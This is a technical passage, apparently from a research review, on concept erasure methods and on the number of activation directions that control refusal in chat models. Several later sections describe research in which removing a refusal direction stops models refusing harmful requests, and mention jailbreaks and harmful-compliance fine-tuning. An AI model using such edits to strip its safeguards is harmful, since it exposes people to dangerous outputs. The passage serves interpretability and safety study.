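The theorem concerns loss, and a linear rule can sometimes have high accuracy even when the class means are equal. Suppose one class has a reading of 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, while a second class has the opposite readings. Both means are zero, so ordinary training would not learn to use the reading. Yet a rule that assigns positive readings to the first class and negative readings to the second would be right 90% of the time. In the gender experiments, however, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

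### One data set, two counts

It is easier to see how INLP ends up removing more directions when the data is noisier. Suppose there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the means again differ by (2, 2). Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4.

The second number is noisier, so the best linear classifier gives it less weight. It divides each difference by its variance, which gives $(2/1,\ 2/4)$, the same direction as (4, 1). The accuracy of a classifier that reads along a direction $u$ is

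$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|u\cdot\delta|}{2\sqrt{u_1^2 + 4u_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\delta = (2, 2)$ and $\Phi(s)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $s$ standard deviations. For the best classifier this is $\Phi(1.12)$, or 87%.

| Direction deleted | Direction left | Best accuracy on what is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | both | 86.8% |
| (4, 1), the best classifier's | (1, −4) | 64.5% |
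| (1, 1), the difference in means | (1, −1) | 50% |

INLP first deletes the classifier's direction. A new classifier is still right 64.5% of the time, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the only remaining direction. It therefore counts two directions, even though one deletion can erase the label from this data.

INLP can need more rounds when the classes differ in more dimensions. If a third number also differs by 2 between the classes and has a variance of 9, the best accuracy starts at 88% and falls to 68%, 56% and finally 50% over three rounds. On data of this kind, if each round finds the best classifier exactly, INLP needs one round for each different variance among the coordinates in which the means differ to erase the label completely. With a hundred different variances, it would need a hundred rounds, while deleting the difference in means would still take one step. The number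 of rounds depends on how the noise varies across coordinates, which has little to do with the concept being erased, such as gender or harm.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for linear regression. The direction that best predicts a label generally differs from the direction of the label's covariance with the data, so INLP can delete more directions than it needs to.

Shah and colleagues deleted the direction of each of their 55 harm probes and found that new probes still worked. This does not show that each kind of harm has a second dimension, because a second round of INLP would also find a working probe in the example above, where deleting one direction is enough to erase the concept. Deleting the difference in means for each kind of harm would have been a better test.

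### How LEACE edits an activation

LEACE, the method after which Belrose and colleagues named their paper, uses both the classifier's direction and the difference in means. Among all linear edits that guard the label, it changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no label the edit simplifies to

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x - \mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta$$

where $w$ is the best classifier's direction and $\delta$ is the difference in means. The classifier determines how much to subtract from each activation, and the subtraction runs along the difference in means. In the two-number example, the average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 if we simply project out (1, 1).

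Two edits that remove the same number of directions can harm a model to very different degrees. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE. With an older method that erases the same labels but ignores correlations within the activations, it rose to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its frequency alone (2.90). Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

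The model clearly relies on part-of-speech information, but a researcher using only the older method would have overestimated how much.

### A rank of one for any yes-or-no label

The theorem holds for any labels, however complicated the rule that produced them. Suppose a researcher labels each request by whether its number of letters is prime. The means of the two groups differ by a single vector, so the erasure rank is at most 1. The same limit applies to labels for harm, deception or refusal, so a rank of 1 cannot show that a model represents any of these simply.

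Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE directly to the pixels of 50-by-50 greyscale photographs of faces. They erased six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards. For each attribute, removing one direction from the 2,500-dimensional pixel space reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of guessing. Raw pixels contain no compact code for smiling, which depends in a complicated way on the shapes of the mouth and cheeks. Removing one direction is still enough because the label has only two values and therefore a rank of 1.

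Some complicated labels have a rank of 0. Suppose an activation consists of ten numbers, each independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether an even number of them are negative. Both classes have a mean of zero in every dimension, so the activation is already linearly guarded. If a network works out the answer and adds it to the activation along a new direction, the rank rises to 1. We can infer from this rank that the network has made the answer available to a linear classifier, but not how much computation the answer took.

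Changing the labels changes the limit without any change in the model:

| Label for a set of requests | Highest possible erasure rank |
|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 1 |
| A harm rating from 0 to 100 | 1 |
| Harmless, or one of 55 kinds of harm | 55 |
| Any combination of 39 values at stake | 39 |

The limit for ratings assumes that the researcher wants to prevent linear regression from predicting the rating, a case to which Belrose and colleagues extend their result. Li and colleagues collected both a harm rating and a set of value categories for the same 150 prompts, so the limit for their data would be 1 direction using the rating or 39 using the categories.

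A high rank is not good evidence of complexity either, because averages from a finite sample are almost never exactly linearly dependent. If a researcher assigned requests to 56 categories at random, the computed rank would almost certainly be 55, given enough activation dimensions and a large enough sample. To find out whether harm is really so varied, the researcher would have to measure the size of each independent difference and choose a threshold for which ones to count, as with principal components.

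Erasure can still be informative if the researcher deletes the direction for one label and tests for another. For example, a researcher could delete the single direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then train a classifier to separate each of the 55 kinds of harm from harmless requests. If all 55 classifiers failed, the kinds of harm would share one linear signal. If the classifier for weapons still succeeded, weapons would have a separate direction. The theorem guarantees neither outcome, because deleting the overall difference in means doesn't force the mean for each kind of harm to match the harmless mean.

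### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Erasing a concept for linear classifiers can leave enough information for nonlinear classifiers to predict it accurately. After R-LACE removed one direction from the GloVe vectors, two nonlinear classifiers, one of them a neural network with a single layer of 128 hidden units, still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, a similar network was 85.0% accurate, although another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance.

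Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains, and even one additional layer can be enough. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane. Suppose that biographies of women lie around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of men around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. But if someone trains a linear model to predict four professions, and each profession occupies one of the quarters, the predicted profession reveals the person's gender with certainty.

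The leak occurs because a classifier with more than two options picks the one with the highest score, and that step is nonlinear. With only two options, the prediction provably can't leak the concept, under a simplifying assumption about the classifiers. A language model's last layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so guarding gender or deception in the final activation does not guarantee that the next token is independent of that concept.

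### Gender within a profession

A concept can also be linearly guarded across a whole data set but remain readable within parts of it. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. Let $t$ be the shift in the average activation from surgeons to nurses, and let $a$ be the shift from men to women in the same profession. The two shifts are perpendicular and have length 1.

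Since 90% of the women and only 10% of the men are nurses, the average woman differs from the average man by $a + 0.8t$. Deleting this direction leaves one reading, the amount of $t$ minus 0.8 times the amount of $a$:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Surgeons | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average over both professions | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overall averages match, so gender is linearly guarded. But within each profession, women still score 0.8 lower than men, and anyone who knows a person's profession can use this difference to infer their gender. The deletion also makes it harder to tell female nurses (0.2) from male surgeons (0.0), who together make up 90% of the data set.

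He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. When a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute are associated, any edit that guards the attribute both overall and within each task group also removes the linear signal for the task. In the example, guarding gender overall means deleting $a + 0.8t$, and guarding it within each profession means deleting $a$. Deleting both also deletes $t$, after which no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons.

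He and colleagues tested this on activations from models that process images. In one case, the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. After LEACE, attackers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers propose a variant of LEACE that matches the means within each task group and accepts that the task itself will reveal some information about the attribute. In the example of profession and gender, an observer who knew only a person's profession could guess their gender correctly 90% of the time.

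The variant can also increase the number of directions that must be removed. A task with two groups has two differences in means, one within each group, so guarding the attribute may take two directions instead of one. For the biographies, which cover 28 professions, it could take 28.

This helps explain why INLP used 300 classifiers on BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues recognized in 2020 that gender might still be readable among nurses even when it was hidden across the whole data set, so they trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. Hiding gender within each profession is a stricter goal than the one R-LACE reached with a single direction, but it would have required at most 28 directions.

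A developer who erases the concept of harm from a model's activations would face the same problem. Harmful requests are more common in some topics than in others, so harm could be linearly guarded over all requests but still easy to detect among requests about chemistry.

### No fixed rank for nonlinear erasure

Against linear classifiers, the erasure rank has an exact formula. If the aim is to stop every possible classifier, the number depends on the full shape of the data. These three cases, all with yes-or-no labels, show how far the two numbers can differ:

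| Data | Rank for linear classifiers | Rank for all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions with different means and the same spread | 1 | 1 |
| Four clusters, one in each quarter of a plane | 0 | 1 |
| The same mean, but a wider spread for one class in each of 50 dimensions | 0 | 50 |

For the four clusters, deleting either axis makes the distributions of the two classes identical. In the last case, any remaining dimension can still be used to predict the label better than chance, because values far from the mean are more likely to come from the class with the wider spread.

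Real activations rarely have such simple shapes, so researchers have to search for a suitable projection. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to make the classes' entire distributions match, whereas LEACE matches only their means. The researcher has to choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the concept better but destroys more of the other information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger write that no single number is best for every purpose.

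Other nonlinear methods do not produce a rank. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to detect the concept, then shifts each activation to a point where the network no longer detects it. Each activation moves in its own direction, so the full set of activations need not lose a dimension.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce a new vector that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that vector and the concept's label. If the vector is independent and the reconstruction is perfect, the vector contains everything in the activation except the concept. Real training only approximates these conditions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can guarantee nonlinear erasure without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since in the worst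 case an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Simai and colleagues also assume that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. In a simulation, their method still worked well when this assumption was slightly violated. But when other information in the activation is related to the concept, it partly reveals the concept, so no method can keep all of that information and hide the concept completely. This probably applies to harm, because a request's topic and wording are part of what makes it harmful.

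## Does one direction control refusal?

The last of the four counts is the number of directions that control a model's behavior. Refusal is a convenient test case because refusals are usually easy to recognize.

### The single-direction result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests for each of several chat models. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

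Part of this result would hold for any yes-or-no behaviour. Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-odds of refusal for a request with activation $x$, meaning the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. For a small change $\Delta$ in the activation,

$$\ell(x + \Delta) \approx \ell(x) + g(x)\cdot\Delta$$

where the gradient $g(x)$ is a single vector. For any one request, a small change therefore affects refusal only through its component along one direction, however complicated the model is. The surprising part of the 2024 result is that the same direction works for very different harmful requests, and that it works for large changes too.

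A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that does. Suppose a model refuses when its readings along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 1.5. Harmful requests have a reading of 1 on each direction, and harmless requests have 0. Removing either direction lowers the sum for a harmful request from 2 to 1, which stops the refusal. Adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. Each direction is therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal, and so is any mixture of the two with positive weights.

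### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found sets like this in real models. They call them concept cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \right\}, \text{ leaving out the zero vector}$$

The vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that form the edges of the cone. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights cannot be negative because a reversed direction would work against refusal.

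The researchers searched for directions by their effect on the model's answers instead of averaging activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that more of them had only a weak effect as the number of dimensions rose. The number of dimensions counted therefore depends partly on how weak an effect a researcher accepts. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

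A cone can also exist in a model that has only one refusal mechanism. In the example above, the model uses a single score, the sum of the two readings. More generally, suppose that refusal depends on the reading along one direction $w$, that harmful requests differ from harmless ones only along $w$, and that the $N$ edges of a cone all overlap equally with $w$. Removing one edge then leaves a share of the score equal to

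$$1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

Removing one edge leaves 50% of the score with two dimensions and 80% with five. If the model refuses only when the score is above 85% of its usual value for harmful requests, all five edges pass the removal test. Directions inside the cone overlap more with $w$, so removing them has a larger effect. A single score would therefore produce the pattern Wollschläger and colleagues observed, in which cones weaken as dimensions are added and the edges weaken first.

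Better evidence for a second mechanism is that the researchers also found a direction that controls refusal but is perpendicular to the difference in means. In the single-score example, the difference in means lies along $w$, so removing a perpendicular direction would change nothing. But in a real model, the difference in means may not match the direction that later layers use, and a direction perpendicular to it could still have a component along $w$.

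### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, removing $v$ leaves the reading along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

This holds only at the layer where $v$ is removed. Suppose a harmful request has a reading of 2 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and a later layer adds half of the $v$ reading to $r$. The reading along $r$ normally rises to 2, but it stays at 1 if $v$ is removed before that layer.

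Wollschläger and colleagues found that, on 128 harmful requests, removing either the difference in means or their perpendicular direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction does not change how strongly the other appears at any layer.

They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last, but still a much stronger one than a random direction. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

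The researchers take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms, but a single score that adds up several independent signals would also fall further as each signal is removed. They note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The experiments are good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but weaker evidence that the model makes several separate decisions.

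### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are unclear or that the model cannot fulfil, such as those that ask it to transcribe audio or treat it as a person. The last is over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

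For each kind, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the range was wide. Hate speech and help with crime had a cosine of 0.92, while over-refusal and incomplete requests had one of −0.06. The averages by group show a clear structure:

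| Directions compared (Gemma) | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two safety or content-policy kinds | 0.77 |
| Two kinds concerning impossible or unclear requests | 0.64 |
| One of each | 0.47 |

All ten kinds use the same pool of ordinary requests as a baseline. As with the harm probes, a shared baseline can give unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5. The average cosine of 0.47 between the groups is therefore no evidence that they have anything in common, but the 0.77 among safety kinds suggests a real shared component.

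Sampling error explains little of the difference between categories. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of 32 requests for the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference either, since every category covers many subjects. In one test, the researchers kept the subjects of safety requests but rewrote the requests to invite the answer that an AI can't do such things. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that gave this reason from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, three produced smaller shifts and two produced none.

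### Many directions, one control

Despite these differences, steering along the 11 directions had similar effects. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each model refused half of each kind without steering. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones across the 11 directions.

This agreement is weak evidence, because a model that refuses almost everything looks the same however it got there. The results at lower strengths are more informative. With the direction for help with crime, Gemma refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones at a moderate strength. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice that strength to reach 100% and 66%. The directions gave Gemma much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones,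 but at different strengths. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception, as steering along it left both refusal rates at about half.

Removing a direction revealed larger differences. After the researchers removed a direction derived from safety requests, Gemma refused almost none of the requests about crime or hate speech that it had refused before:

| Kind of request (Gemma) | Still refused after removal | Main reason given when steered along this kind's direction |
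|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0% | safety (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0% | safety (72%) |
| Professional advice | 6% | safety (100%) |
| Incomplete | 34% | unclear request (76%) |
| Indeterminate | 45% | inability (92%) |
| Unsupported | 45% | inability (100%) |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | inability (100%) |

Llama and Qwen also continued to refuse many of the requests in the last four rows, but some of their refusal rates were lower, down to 11% for incomplete requests in Llama. The researchers chose the test requests based on Gemma's behaviour, so the figures for Llama and Qwen do not measure the change from each model's own starting point.

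Simple geometry can explain why adding directions makes them look alike while removing them does not. Suppose that two kinds of refusal have directions $r_i$ and $r_j$ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $\rho$. Adding $\alpha r_i$ raises the reading along $r_j$ by $\alpha\rho$. Removing $r_i$ from an activation that lies along $r_j$ leaves a share of the reading equal to

$$r_j \cdot (r_j - \rho\, r_i) = 1 - \rho^2$$

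At the between-group average of 0.47, a researcher can steer along the "wrong" direction and get the same effect by using about 2.1 times the strength. Removing the wrong direction leaves 78% of the reading, and there is no strength setting to increase to compensate. At the average of 0.77 among safety kinds, removal leaves 41%.

Joad and colleagues found the same contrast in another experiment. Removing the direction for any one of the 11 kinds from Gemma stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed set of requests, but adding any one of them could make Gemma refuse nearly everything. The direction for general harmful requests had almost no effect in this experiment, so the safety direction behind the table above apparently came from a different selection of requests. The label "the safety direction" can therefore refer to vectors with very different effects.

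### What "refused or not" leaves out

Steering along the 11 directions produced different kinds of refusal, a difference that a refusal rate doesn't measure. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, steering along one direction made it answer that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. Another made it say that it did not understand the question, and a third made it say that stealing is illegal and immoral. In Llama, the reasons matched the directions less consistently. For example, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals that cited safety.

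The outcome measure limits how many directions an experiment can reveal, much as the number of labels limits the erasure rank. If a researcher sorts answers into $k$ types, there are $k - 1$ independent log-odds, each with its own gradient, so small changes to the activation for one request can affect the outcome through at most $k - 1$ directions. With two types, refused and answered, the limit is 1. Joad and colleagues also sorted answers into five types (four reasons for refusing, plus not refusing), which raises the limit to 4.

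In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured the wording of refusals while the decision to refuse stayed mostly fixed. They studied two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B refuses, harmful requests and questions about its hidden instructions. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish those requests from neutral questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.252, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

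They then added a difference-in-means direction for harmful requests to the activations for questions about hidden instructions. At the highest strength, the rate of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its stated reason was now that the information might hurt others. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "language model" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75.

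The paper also compares the two classifier directions with the difference in means for harmful requests. The cosines are 0.68 and 0.24, from which Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the single refusal direction is a mixture of components for different categories. The 0.68 is poor evidence for this, because the classifier direction and the difference in means both come from the same contrast between harmful and neutral requests, and the two methods can give different directions even for a single concept. The classifiers also had only ten examples per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so many other directions would have separated the examples perfectly.

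The ablation experiment is more convincing. Removing 250 SAE latents associated with harmful requests cut the refusal rate for those requests from 100% to 55%, while Gemma still refused every question about hidden instructions. Removing 250 latents associated with questions about hidden instructions cut the refusal rate for those questions to 35%, while Gemma still refused 95% of harmful requests. The tests used no more than 20 requests of each kind, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

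### Shared latents and a specialised tail

To explain why different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE latents that fire more often on refused requests than on ordinary ones. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the decoder directions of the ten latents with the largest difference in firing rate. Steering along these averages again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random sets of latents had much weaker and less regular effects.

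For a broader comparison, they listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each kind of refusal, at each of three layers of Gemma. They describe a core of latents shared by all 11 kinds and a tail specific to one or a few. The tail includes latents for stock tips, requests to draw a picture and requests to transcribe audio.

The core is probably smaller than the paper states. It reports that 878 to 893 latents at each layer appear in all 11 lists. But those latents must also be shared by every pair of lists, and the paper's own pairwise comparisons limit the core to at most 787, 767 and 731 latents at the three layers. This overlap is still large, since two random lists would share only about 61. But some of it may be an artefact of the lists' length. Few latents fire on any one request, so a list of 1,000 may include many that fire on neither the refused requests nor the ordinary ones. Such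 latents could appear in every list without having anything to do with refusal.

Some shared latents also had different meanings for different kinds of requests. A language model labelled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" when given examples about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when given requests that the model being studied could not fulfil. The latent may represent something more general, such as a request that the model should not simply carry out.

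### Judging harm and refusing

A model might represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To separate the representation of harmfulness from refusal, they looked at cases in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

At the last token of the user's request, the activations for these mistakes mostly resembled those for other requests with the same level of harm. At the last token before the answer begins, they resembled those for other requests that received the same response. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

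Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so refusal rates alone would not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

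This opposite effect is strong evidence that the directions do different things. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers applied the refusal direction to every token and the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question.

The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. The same average for refusal directions was 0.89. If every pair were equally similar, the first principal component would account for at least 60% of the harmfulness directions and at least 89% of the refusal directions.

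The differences between categories affected the model's judgements. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made Qwen2 answer "No" to the question about harm for every request in that category. The direction for adult content worked equally well. The one for political campaigning succeeded in only 32% of cases, and the direction averaged over all categories did so in 52%.

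This variety matters for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests that had been persuasively reworded to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, it caught only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the relevant categories raised this to between 83% and 95%. A detector built on Llama 2, whose harmfulness directions are more alike, caught at least 80% in almost every category without such examples. This result is less impressive because the same detector classified only 35% of safe messages correctly on another test.

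### The case for one dimension

The single-direction account still explains much about refusals of harmful requests. Gemma's six safety directions have an average cosine of 0.77, so by the formula used for the harm and morality probes, the first principal component accounts for at least 81% of them. Maskey and colleagues found a similar 79.7% for harmful refusals in Llama, although a common baseline may have raised both figures.

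The different kinds of refusal also share some of the mechanism that controls whether a model refuses. When Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds, removing it generally suppressed refusals more broadly than removing the direction for a single kind. This would make sense if a model represented many reasons for refusing but combined them into one signal before it began to answer. Fine-grained latents, separate harm categories and a single control could then coexist in one model, at different stages of processing.

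A refusal signal would be useful for changing whether a model refuses, but a poor guide to whether the model represents a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training, weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Training a model on examples of harmful compliance also made it accept harmful requests, but hardly changed its internal measure of their harmfulness.
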